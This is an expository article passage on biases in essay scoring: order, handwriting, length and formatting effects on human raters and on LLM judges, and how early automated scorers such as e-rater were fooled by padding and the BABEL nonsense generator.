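Warnings had not protected human markers from contrast effects, and they worked little better on the model. Telling it to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the total effect on numerical scores, and neither did step-by-step reasoning, though the researchers tested these with only one model on one task. The warning did improve accuracy in a separate classification task with company data.

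### Two answers side by side

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI judges comparing two answers could favour one because of its position, and this position bias soon became one of their best-known faults. More recent results don't support a general rule about which position judges favour. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) tested three models on three tasks that required choosing between texts. Jev favoured the second position every time, Clef had almost no preference, and Perplexity's preference changed direction from task to task.

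A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and subtract it from its results on another. Telling the models that readers had endorsed one of the texts had a more consistent effect than position did, making all three models more likely to choose that text on every task.

### Criteria, score labels and examples

An AI judge that scores several criteria in one reply has already written the first score when it scores the second. Sunkavalli's test of separate calls doesn't show whether scores would change if grammar came before ideas instead of after. Little was known about the effect of criteria order even for people when Kim studied it among raters of second-language essays in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect*.

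*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges' scores also shifted when the researchers reordered or relabelled the rubric's score levels. The researchers recommend some unusual layouts, such as listing the levels from highest to lowest or labelling them with letters or Roman numerals.

Rao and Callison-Burch's software shuffles the options instead. To test whether this helped, they turned shuffling off for three judges scoring their synthetic chatbot conversations. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4-nano, and rose by 4.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gain for Llama means little, because its agreement with the reference labels was no better than chance. Each result also comes from a single run of 480 decisions, so differences of this size could be partly noise.

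Worked examples can shift a judge's scale, and some developers use them for that purpose. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes adding one scored answer from the same category to the prompt as a fixed point of comparison. The researchers tried a good example, a bad one, one of each, and one from a different category. Rao and Callison-Burch balance the verdicts in their examples because a judge given four passing examples out of five may lean toward passing most answers. Removing the examples changed accuracy by −0.6, −2.7 and +2.1 points for the same three judges. These experiments vary which examples are in the prompt, or whether there are any, so they don't show how much the order of a given set matters.

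A fixed layout or set of examples usually affects which texts reach a pass mark more than how the texts rank, as a judge's severity does. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, changing the score format raised or lowered the ratings but left the texts in much the same order.

### Remedies for people and for models

The Canvas researchers recommend grading in random order. The fiftieth essay still loses marks, but it belongs to a different student each time, so the losses tend to even out over a course. A single examination gives the losses no chance to even out, but a second rater who reads the essays in a different order can help, because an essay that follows brilliant work in one pile will probably follow something ordinary in the other. The Chinese examination used both methods, with random distribution and at least two raters per essay.

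When Meadows and Billington wrote their review, the British exam board AQA told its examiners to mark one school at a time and, as far as possible, in order of candidate number. An average script from an excellent school would have been marked after a long run of excellent ones. Universities can limit fatigue by giving each grader fewer scripts, but this costs more.

Scoring each response in a fresh call completely removes the influence of other responses on an AI judge, which no method can do for human raters. This costs more than scoring a batch in one call because each call repeats the instructions. Developers can keep earlier scores without including them in the prompt.

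Comparisons of two answers need both answers in the same call, so developers usually correct for position by running each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Suppose a judge would pick answer A 60% of the time if position had no effect, but being second adds 10 percentage points to an answer's chance of winning. A wins 50% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes second, which averages to the correct 60%. Swapping works whichever position the judge favours.

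Order effects are harder to correct in batches. Li and Ding say that shuffling the items and averaging the results usually identifies the best one, because a better proposal is still accepted more often than a worse one under the same conditions. When items are close in quality, Li and Ding recommend a Williams square, a set of orders in which each item appears equally often in every position and equally often directly after every other item. A full set for 30 proposals takes 30 batches.

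Shuffling can fail when we compare two groups. Suppose one research method produces two middling proposals, each with a 50% chance of acceptance when order has no effect. Another produces a strong proposal with an 88% chance and a weak one with a 12% chance, so both groups average 50%. Now suppose that earlier acceptances lower every proposal by one unit on the scale of θ. The middling proposals fall to 27% each, while the strong one falls to 73% and the weak one to 5%, which average 39%. The second method now seems better by 12 percentage points, although the order effect was the same one unit for all four proposals.

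More shuffled batches would only measure this false difference more precisely. Li and Ding recommend using their model to estimate each proposal's quality, then comparing those estimates instead of the acceptance rates.

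## Handwriting, length and formatting

An essay's appearance can change its score even when the rater reads it on its own. Researchers measure this by comparing the scores of two versions of an essay that differ only in appearance. In 1927 a researcher named James had teachers score four average compositions by high-school seniors, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later, the teachers scored the same compositions with the handwriting reversed. The neater versions scored 9 points higher. Because two compositions became neater and two became messier, any general change in the teachers' severity would have cancelled out.

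Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, describe this experiment and combine the results of 17 later papers. They express each effect in standard deviations, so −0.5 means that the average score fell by half a standard deviation:

| Change to the essay | Number of comparisons | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Messy instead of neat handwriting, school pupils | 5 | −1.03 |
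| Messy instead of neat handwriting, college students | 4 | −0.39 |
| Grammar errors added | 5 | −0.56 |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 |
| Spelling errors added | 5 | −0.38 |

In most of the handwriting, spelling and grammar experiments, raters were supposed to judge only the content. Many raters scored the same one or two essays, so the standard deviation largely reflects disagreement among raters. In the typing experiments, a few raters scored many essays, so the standard deviation largely reflects differences between essays. The figures for handwriting and typing are not directly comparable, so −1.03 doesn't mean that messy handwriting puts a pupil a full standard deviation behind her classmates.

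In *Essay Grades* (1972), Huck and Bounds compared graders who had neat handwriting with graders who had messy handwriting. Only the graders with neat handwriting gave lower grades to messy essays.

### Typed and handwritten essays

*Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay* (Farnum, Fowles and colleagues, 1992) found that essays by trainee teachers scored higher on average when handwritten than when typed, whichever way the student had originally written them. The ETS researchers typed out handwritten essays and copied typed ones by hand, then had readers score all the versions. They had expected that if neat handwriting helps, typing would help even more.

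Russell and Tao (2004), in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, found the same with 60 essays by American eighth-graders. The handwritten originals averaged 15.30 out of 20, while exact typed copies averaged 14.02, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. Raters in an earlier study said they preferred handwriting because errors are easier to overlook in it, readers expect a typed text to be finished, and some readers feel closer to a writer whose handwriting they can see. Correcting the spelling in the typed copies raised their average to 14.83, but this gain was not statistically significant.

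A study by the testing company ACT gave a different result. Wolfe, Bolton and colleagues (1993), in *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays From a Standardized Writing Assessment*, also copied essays in both directions. The average scores on a six-point scale were:

| How the student wrote the essay | Original | Copy in the other format |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 3.50 | 3.27 |
| On a computer | 4.10 | 3.83 |

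Typed copies of handwritten essays scored 0.23 lower than the originals, and handwritten copies of typed essays scored 0.27 lower. In the essays the researchers checked, the copyists had added an average of two errors each, and the copies also looked shorter, so more than the format had changed. If copying lowers scores by the same amount in both directions, that amount is 0.25, the average of the two drops, and typing itself made almost no difference, raising scores by 0.02.

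This affects the review by Graham and colleagues, because all seven of its typing comparisons use typed copies of handwritten essays. The review counts the ACT study as evidence of a penalty for typing, although the other half of that study suggests the opposite. But copying errors can't explain all the results. Farnum and colleagues found an advantage for handwriting in both directions, and Russell and Tao found only three copying errors when they checked 3,524 words.

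The preference for handwriting can also reverse. In *Presentation-mode effects in large-scale writing assessments* (Canz, Hoffmann and Kania, 2020), intensively trained raters scored 430 German school essays, and the typed copies scored slightly higher than the handwritten originals, by about 0.1 points. A testing programme that accepts both formats therefore has to measure the effect with its own raters rather than use another programme's correction.

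### What training achieved

Ordinary training in using a rubric did not remove these effects in any of the studies Graham and colleagues reviewed. Russell and Tao gave four raters additional training about the effect. The raters learned about the earlier research, scored the same essays in handwritten and typed form, and discussed the differences. The trainers also suggested that they keep a mental count of errors while reading. These raters then gave the handwritten essays an average of 15.07 and the typed copies 15.22. Most of the change came from higher scores for the typed copies.

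Four raters are too few to show that such training reliably works. Farnum and colleagues also revised their training to include essays in both formats and warn readers that typed ones look shorter, but this reduced the gap by only about 25%. Russell and Tao also tried printing the typed essays in a font that looks like handwriting. The gap disappeared, but half of the raters complained that the essays were hard to read, and some said they had relied on a general impression.

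### When a longer essay deserves a higher score

Length, unlike handwriting, can be evidence of quality. The grade 8 pupil whose letter about school hours ignored working parents could improve it by adding a paragraph about them, which would also make it longer. In the ACT study, the students who chose to write on computers produced about 75 more words than those who wrote by hand, and their essays had more precise vocabulary and fewer errors. A rater who scored these essays higher would not necessarily have been rewarding length.

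Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, argues that length matters so much because of the kind of test. He compared how well length predicts scores when students have different amounts of time. The last column here is the square root of the middle one:

| Time allowed | Share of the variance in scores that length predicts | Equivalent correlation |
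|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| 1 hour | about 20% | about 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |

In a set of untimed psychology essays with a 1,250-word limit, the share was only 1.7%. Perelman concludes that length becomes the main influence on scores when students must write quickly about something they may never have thought about.

The same pattern would appear if length were a fair sign of ability in a short test. In 25 minutes, a student who thinks of arguments quickly and writes fluently will produce more than one who struggles, while in three days both can write as much as they want. Word limits also weaken the correlation by making all the essays similar in length. The figures therefore don't show how much of the credit for length students deserve. That depends partly on whether the assessment is meant to measure fluent writing under time pressure,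 which may matter more in a test of basic writing skills than in a university course.

### Separating length from quality

Researchers can estimate how much length adds with a partial correlation, which measures how closely length and score are related among essays of the same quality. If L is length, S is the score and Q is an independent measure of quality, then

partial correlation = (r_LS − r_LQ × r_SQ) ÷ √[(1 − r_LQ²) × (1 − r_SQ²)]

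Here r_LS is the ordinary correlation between length and score, and the other two are defined the same way. Suppose length correlates at 0.6 with both score and quality, and score correlates at 0.8 with quality. The partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8) ÷ √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.12 ÷ 0.48 = 0.25. Most of the original correlation came from better essays being longer, but some of it remains.

An estimate of length bias depends on how well essay quality is measured. If the quality measure comes from a panel that also likes long essays, the estimate will miss some of the bias. If the measure contains a lot of random error, it will fail to account for some real quality, and the effect of that quality on scores will be mistaken for length bias.

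Comparing essays with the same content avoids this problem. A researcher can pad an essay with sentences that repeat earlier points, then compare the scores of the two versions. The longer version deserves no extra credit, and it may deserve less if the rubric values concise writing. But the researcher can't easily be sure that the added sentences contribute nothing, since an example or a restatement can help a reader.

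### Length, formatting and tone in pairwise judging

An AI judge that reads typed text never sees the pupil's handwriting. No More Marking's *Can AI solve handwriting bias* describes a system that transcribes pupils' scripts before AI judges compare them. In one case, a teacher and the AI disagreed, and the teacher conceded on review that poor handwriting had influenced her. This is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no data. Transcription could introduce an error if the software corrects the pupil's spelling.

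Typed text has an appearance of its own, because chatbots often use headings, lists and bold type. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether these features affect judges that compare two answers. In 50 pairs, the content was the same but one answer had formatting and the other was plain prose. In another 50, one answer was an expanded version about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge was supposed to call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other:

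| Judge | Bias towards formatting | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

If a judge never called a tie, a score of +0.76 would mean it chose the formatted answer 88% of the time. Claude's apparent preference for short answers rests on a difference of only six pairs and could be chance. When Soumik cut answers short so that the longer one was more complete, all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

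Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. The five AI judges were all models from 2024 or 2025. GPT-4o chose the formatted answer 53% of the time, and the other four chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people and 30 pairs are too few to show how much readers in general value formatting, but those four models seem to prefer it much more strongly than the two people did.

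Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested whether appearance could make a judge choose a wrong answer. For the test of tone, they rewrote wrong answers in confident language and correct ones in hesitant language. For the test of formatting, they gave wrong solutions to mathematics problems step headings and neatly typeset equations, and left the correct solutions plain. They also used an existing test of length. Each test had 500 pairs, and the judges chose the correct answer this often:

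| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 91.2% | 92.8% |

Claude was rarely misled, and some of the errors may have come from mistakes in the judge's mathematics rather than from appearance. By contrast, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 judges systematically preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones.

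These results are compatible with Soumik's. A capable judge can usually choose between a correct answer and a wrong one based on correctness, but when two answers have the same content, their appearance can determine the choice. Formatting is therefore likely to matter most when a developer compares two models that both get most questions right.

Yin and colleagues also tried warning the judges about the bias. The warning changed accuracy on length and formatting by no more than 1.2 percentage points in either direction, but it raised accuracy on tone by 3.6 points for each of the two weaker judges. Asking the judge to review its first verdict for the bias and then decide again worked better. This raised accuracy for all nine combinations of judge and test, and Gemma's accuracy on length rose from 76.4% to 91.6%.

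The reviewing judge was told which bias to look for, however. When Claude was told to look for any bias, its accuracy on length was 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when it was told to look for length. In the tests of formatting and tone, the more impressive answer was always the wrong one. A judge that marked down every answer with headings would have improved on this test, but it might then reject correct answers that use them. A fairer test would include pairs in which the well-formatted answer is the right one.

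### Length in rubric scoring

A rubric may reduce the influence of appearance, because a judge that checks whether an answer mentions tweezers doesn't have to decide which answer seems better. In a study of Taiwanese examination questions, Lin found that longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, with a median correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. But one family of models wrote answers about 2.3 times as long as the other's, and the two families' average scores were almost identical, at 0.868 and 0.875 out of 1. Lin concludes that the judges were rewarding completeness. An answer that covers more of the criteria tends to be longer, but a wordier style doesn't raise the score.

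This explanation is plausible, but Lin did not hold the content fixed. If the longer answers were slightly worse, a preference for length could have offset this. Low scores for the longer answers on a few questions could also hide a small advantage for them on the rest. Padding the same answers and scoring them again would settle the question.

Adding a criterion about length doesn't guarantee that the judge will notice when an answer is too long. In the 100 synthetic chatbot conversations that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test Gemini 3 Flash, one criterion asked whether the answer was too brief, too verbose or just right. The judge's verdicts were:

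| Reference label | Judged too brief | Judged too verbose | Judged just right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too brief (20 answers) | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| Too verbose (14 answers) | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Just right (66 answers) | 1 | 0 | 65 |

The judge caught 70% of the answers that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too long. Its overall accuracy of 81% hides this, because two-thirds of the answers were the right length.

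The reference labels are uncertain. A second annotation of half the conversations agreed with the first on length at a kappa of only 0.51. The longest answer was 497 words, and a model trained on long chatbot answers may not have judged that excessive. The result is still a reason for developers to test a criterion on padded answers before relying on it, especially in training, where answers can grow longer.

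The tests by Soumik and by Yin and colleagues used pairwise comparisons, so they don't show how much headings or a confident tone affect rubric scores. These features probably affect scores more on a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly" than on one that requires a particular fact.

### Length-controlled scoring

Developers who compare models by how often their answers win can correct the win rates for length. Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The idea is to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. A simplified version is

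chance of winning = σ(a + b × extra length)

As before, σ turns any number into a probability. The model's advantage at equal length is a, and the effect of extra length on the judge is b. The developer estimates both from many comparisons in which the difference in length varies, then sets the extra length to zero.

Suppose b is 0.5 for every 100 words, and a model beats the baseline in 70% of the comparisons in which its answer is 100 words longer. A 70% chance corresponds to 0.85 before σ is applied. Subtracting 0.5 for the extra length leaves 0.35, which corresponds to a win rate of 59%.

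This correction has the same weakness as a partial correlation without a good measure of quality. If longer answers win because they contain more useful information, b includes that benefit, and removing it penalises the model for being thorough. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a 2024 analysis that split win rates into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part due to the amount of information. The analysis concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, so much of the advantage a length control removes may be deserved. In Lin's data, a control based on the correlation within each question would lower the wordier family's scores, even though its average score was no higher.

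The correction also has to be estimated separately for each judge. Soumik's judges ranged from a clear preference for longer answers to none, so a value of b estimated with Llama would overcorrect the verdicts of GPT-4o. Because the formula adjusts a model's overall win rate, it doesn't show which individual verdicts were wrong.

Controlling for length doesn't remove a judge's preference for headings and lists. A developer can add terms for headings and lists to the formula, or remove the formatting from both answers before the judge sees them, much as a school might type up all its essays. Software can remove formatting without adding the copying errors that affected the ACT study. But if the user asked for a table, removing it also removes part of what the judge should be scoring.

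## How essay-scoring programs work and why nonsense essays scored well

Before language models, testing companies used automated essay scorers that had to rely on length and similar features because they couldn't tell whether an argument made sense. These programs agreed with human raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other, but they also gave high scores to meaningless essays.

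### Page's proxies

Ellis Page and his colleagues at the University of Connecticut started work on an early essay-scoring program, Project Essay Grade, in December 1964. Page saw that a computer could not measure the qualities teachers cared about, so it would have to measure things that tend to accompany them. In a 1966 article quoted in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), he called the quality itself a "trin" and its measurable stand-in a "prox". His example was diction. The computer could not judge whether a pupil had chosen apt words, but it could calculate the share of words missing from a list of common ones. Pupils with better diction probably use more uncommon words, so this share can stand in for diction.

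Page, in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, describes the first trial, from the mid-1960s. At least four teachers judged the overall quality of each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the program measured 30 features. Some of them correlated with the teachers' judgements as follows:

| Feature | Correlation with the teachers' judgements |
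|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 |
| Average word length | 0.51 |
| Number of commas | 0.34 |
| Length of the essay in words | 0.32 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 |
| Apostrophes | −0.23 |
| Words from a list of common words | −0.48 |

Teachers wouldn't mark an essay down for its apostrophes, but apostrophes may have predicted lower marks because chatty essays contain more contractions. A proxy only has to correlate with quality in the essays at hand.

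Together, the 30 features correlated with the teachers' judgements at 0.71. Page then used half the essays to set the features' weights and had the program grade the other half. He printed a table of the correlations among the program and four teachers, and asked readers to guess which of the five was the computer. All the correlations were between 0.44 and 0.61, and the program's did not stand out.

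Critics told Page that a computer might grade spelling and punctuation but would fail on originality. He had teachers rate another 256 essays on five traits, and used the same 30 features to predict the ratings. After corrections for chance and for disagreement among the teachers, the correlation was 0.78 for creativity and 0.69 for mechanics. Page concluded that the problem with creativity was the teachers' unreliable ratings, not the program. But counts of commas and letters contain no information about whether an idea is new. More likely, the pupils whom teachers considered creative also used longer and more varied words, or a halo effect raised their creativity ratings.

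Page acknowledged that the program largely ignored word order, so an essay would have kept most of its score even if the words in each sentence were shuffled.

### How e-rater calculates a score

ETS has used its own program, e-rater, since 1999. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version with ten features:

| Quality | What the program measures |
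|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | Four separate rates of errors or weaknesses per word |
| Organisation | How far the essay falls short of a standard five-paragraph essay |
| Development | The average length of the essay's parts, such as main points and supporting ideas |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are, and how many letters they have on average |
| Vocabulary for the topic | Which score level's essays have the most similar words, and how similar the words are to those of the best essays |

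The program finds many grammatical errors by checking how often each pair of neighbouring words appears in a large collection of edited text. It counts a pair as a possible error if the pair appears much less often than expected. To measure organisation, the program divides the essay into parts, using a method trained on essays that people had labelled. The standard essay has an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion. A missing part lowers the score, but a fourth main point doesn't raise it.

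Attali and Burstein tried to make the features fairly independent of length, but they still depend on it partly. A longer supporting idea raises the development score, regardless of its content. The error rates also favour long essays slightly, because the program adds 1 to each error count before dividing by the number of words. A 200-word essay with no grammatical errors therefore has a rate of 1/200, while a 1,000-word essay with none has a rate of 1/1,000.

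To combine the features, the program first converts each one to a number of standard deviations above or below average. If z₁ to z₁₀ are these numbers and w₁ to w₁₀ are their weights, then

score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)

The constants a and b give the program's scores the same average and spread as a human rater's. The weights usually come from regression, which finds those that best predict human scores on a set of training essays, but experts can also set them by hand. Organisation and development generally had the largest weights, while the two topic features together had about 15% of the total.

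### A scorer with three features

A smaller scorer shows how this arithmetic can reward nonsense. Suppose a school has a large set of essays with human scores from 1 to 6. The essays average 350 words with a standard deviation of 100, 4.5 letters per word with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 3 errors per 100 words with a standard deviation of 1.5. Regression on the human scores gives

score = 3.5 + 0.6 × length + 0.4 × word length − 0.3 × errors

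where each feature is in standard deviations from its average. The weights are reasonable, because in these essays the better writers did write more, use longer words and make fewer mistakes.

Now a pupil submits 600 words of sentences like "Punctual adolescence invariably illuminates the jurisdiction of breakfast." The grammar is fine and the words are long. The scores come out like this:

| Essay | Words | Letters per word | Errors per 100 words | Score |
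|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 200 | 4.2 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Typical | 350 | 4.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Strong | 500 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Fluent nonsense | 600 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 6.5, reduced to 6 |

The nonsense beats the strong essay because it is longer and has longer words. No feature measures meaning, so its absence costs nothing.

Perelman compares proxies to a home library. A visitor who sees three walls of books and concludes that the owner reads a lot will usually be right, but people can also buy books by the foot. Relying on proxies can also give good writing a low score. Perelman reports that Mark Shermis, a strong supporter of automated scoring, ran Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early programs, and it got only 2s and 3s.

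### Why good agreement didn't reveal the problem

Developers mostly tested these programs by comparing their scores with human scores. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, a collection of ETS research on an American admissions test for graduate school, report these correlations for a version of e-rater without the two topic features:

| Essay | Two human raters | A human rater and e-rater |
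|---|---|---|
| GRE, opinion on an issue | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GRE, critique of an argument | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language | 0.70 | 0.76 |

On two of the three tasks, the program agreed with a human scorer more closely than a second human scorer did, although none of its features depended on the essay's topic.

These correlations come from essays by people who were mostly trying to write well. In such essays, long words and full paragraphs usually come with ideas, so scores based on the words will agree with those of a reader who judges the ideas. The correlation depends heavily on how many writers exploit the scorer. Suppose the three-feature scorer correlates with human scores at 0.75 on 1,000 ordinary essays, and both sets of scores average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Adding one nonsense essay that gets a 6 from the program and a 1 from the human rater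 lowers the correlation to 0.74. If a tenth of the essays were like that, it would fall to about 0.08.

Attali and Burstein themselves thought agreement was insufficient evidence that a program is valid. They point out that a program that scores essays only by length can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, yet is clearly not valid. Barkaoui and Woodworth similarly note that people and programs may give an essay the same mark for different reasons.

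Part of the agreement might also come from the way people score. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by an American association of English teachers, argues that programs match human raters because testing companies train the raters to score like programs, for example by telling them not to judge whether information is accurate. One of the ETS studies seems to support this, since adding the topic features hardly improved the prediction of human scores, and the researchers concluded that content had not mattered much to the raters. But these features only compare vocabulary. A good argument and a bad one on the same topic can use much the same words, so the raters may have considered the quality of the argument even though the features could not detect it.

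### Experts try to mislead e-rater

To find faults that ordinary essays would not reveal, ETS invited 27 people to write essays that an early version of e-rater would score wrongly. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) reports the results. The writers included students, linguistics professors, ETS specialists in writing assessment and the coordinator of a university language centre. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including some of the cue words it used.

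The researchers asked each writer to respond to two GRE topics, with one essay on each that should score too high and another that should score too low. The writers also had to explain their predictions. Two trained readers then scored the essays. They knew the general purpose of the study but not what each writer was attempting. According to the summary in Wendler and Bridgeman, the results were:

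| | Meant to score too high | Meant to score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 30 | 24 |
| e-rater's score differed from the readers' average in the predicted direction | 26 (87%) | 10 (42%) |
| It differed by at least one point | 20 (67%) | 6 (25%) |
| It differed by at least three points | 3 | 0 |

Another nine essays came without a prediction. Across all the essays, e-rater's score was within one point of a reader's on about 65%, and the readers were within one point of each other on 92%. In a study of ordinary essays from about the same period, e-rater had been within one point of human raters 93% of the time.

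The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Another was to repeat a paragraph but reword its first sentence, change a few key words and reorder the other sentences. Essays that rambled, missed the point or used faulty logic also got inflated scores, as long as they included relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. According to NCTE's account, some essays with top scores from e-rater agreed with the argument they were supposed to criticise.

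Some of the essays that e-rater scored too low had subtle transitions between ideas and frequent literary allusions. It was harder to write an essay that scored too low than one that scored too high, probably because the essay had to be good but lack the features that normally accompany good writing. A careful argument usually takes several developed paragraphs and some precise vocabulary, and e-rater would give credit for both. A writer could get too high a score by adding length, topic words and complex sentences to an essay with no good argument.

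The experts showed that they could raise e-rater's scores without improving their essays. But they set out to exploit the program with inside information, so their success rate doesn't show how often it overscored essays in real examinations. ETS later added filters for repetition and off-topic writing.

### The BABEL generator

Les Perelman, who directed writing programmes at MIT, had also been looking for ways to get undeserved scores from essay-scoring programs. By his account, supporters of the programs replied that expert writers could do this but students could not. He says in *BABEL Generator* that he therefore decided to use another computer program, which would be less intelligent than any student.

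In 2014 he built the generator, BABEL (Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language), with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang from MIT and Milo Beckman from Harvard. They met once a week and had a working version in four weeks. The user types one to three keywords, and the program produces about 500 words of mostly grammatical nonsense around them. The team based the design largely on the published description of e-rater's features, so the essays are full of long, rare words.

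The published samples suggest that the generator filled in stock sentence patterns. One essay begins "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind", and another begins "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Both then place their subject within the study of philosophy or the theory of knowledge and mention something the writer learned in class. The generator also varies the keyword, so "student" becomes "pupil" or "educatee".

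The team got high scores from all four scoring programs it could access, including e-rater. Pearson, another testing company, had refused in 2012 to let Perelman test its program. He tested e-rater by paying to use an ETS website where students could practise for the GRE. The site accepted essays of up to 1,000 words, so he made longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs at random.

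Perelman published the length and score of all 38 essays that got a score. None got less than 4 out of 6:

| Length in words | Essays | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–896 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 910–946 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Sixteen essays got the top score, and 14 of them were within 50 words of the limit. Another essay, at 1,071 words, got no score because it was too long. The site's feedback on the successful essays included praise for "a clear and insightful position on the issue".

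The longer BABEL essays had no better content than the shorter ones, unlike longer essays by real students, so the table is unusually direct evidence that e-rater rewarded length itself. Perelman didn't assign lengths at random within each topic, and there were few short essays, but the pattern was similar for both types of GRE essay.

The ETS evaluation in Wendler and Bridgeman helps explain why length had been a useful proxy. The evaluators found that many genuine essays exceeded e-rater's earlier limit of 800 words. Most of these were under 1,000 words, and within that group, 35% of the opinion essays and 74% of the critiques had received the highest score. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words so that e-rater could score them. The change made sense for those writers, but it also let others pad their essays with another 200 words.

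A BABEL essay would not have earned a 6 in the real GRE, because a person also read every essay. ETS's published descriptions differ on whether e-rater's score could count towards the final mark, but under both, if e-rater and the human rater disagreed widely, a second person scored the essay and only the human scores counted. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes a filter that ETS has since developed for BABEL essays. Perelman replied that no student could use the generator in an examination anyway. He was concerned that students could memorise rare words and learn to pad their sentences.

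### Smaller changes to real essays

Students who want a higher score are more likely to decorate a real essay than to write nonsense. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014), in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, tested one way to do this by replacing some words with longer and rarer ones. Perelman reports that scores rose only modestly, but he objects that the researchers replaced just 5% of the words, or 10 in a 200-word essay.

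The three-feature scorer may explain why the two experiments came out so differently. Replacing 5% of an essay's words with words four letters longer raises the average word length by 0.2 letters, which adds 0.27 points. A BABEL essay can have rare words throughout and also be twice as long. The study by Bejar and colleagues is probably a better guide to what a student could gain by substituting a few impressive words, while Perelman's shows what someone could gain by writing nonsense.

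In the same year, Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed testing a program's susceptibility to such tricks before anyone uses it in an examination. They demonstrated their approach on programs that scored short answers. A patent that ETS applied for in 2014, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines*, sets out a method of this kind:

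1. Have the program score a set of real answers.
2. Alter every answer in a way that imitates a trick, such as repeating the whole answer or adding words from the question.
3. Have the program score the altered answers.
4. Subtract the first average score from the second.

If the original answers average 1.4 points and the altered ones 1.9, the trick raises the average score by 0.5 points. Nobody has to mark the altered answers by hand, because the tester chooses changes that add nothing of value.

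The same steps work for combinations of tricks. In the patent's example, the testers repeated each answer up to two extra times, added 0, 15 or 30 words from the question, and added one of six amounts of academic vocabulary, up to 30 words, from a list. This gives 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 versions of each answer, including the original. When there are too many combinations to test, the software can skip unpromising ones, such as a fourth repetition when a third lowers the score.

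The testers tried three scoring programs on ten questions. The best combination raised one program's average score by more than a point on four of the questions. Repeating the answer twice raised that program's scores by only 0.18 points on average and affected the other two less. Adding words from the question raised scores at least somewhat on all three.

The gains of more than a point come from the most successful combination of tricks for each question, so a student who didn't know which to use would probably gain less. But the averages include answers that were already good and had little room to improve, so a student with a weak answer could gain more.

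### Passing with a list of keywords

Short-answer questions usually test knowledge, not writing, so the right words are stronger evidence of a good answer than they are in an essay, but short answers are also easier to game. In 2020, students reportedly passed automatically graded short answers by listing keywords instead of answering the question. On the question about why washing dries faster on a windy day, a student might write "evaporation, damp air, wind, drier air, water vapour". A program that only checks for these terms would give the list full marks, even though it doesn't explain what the wind does. Such reports show that students can find a trick without expert knowledge of the program, though not how common the practice was.

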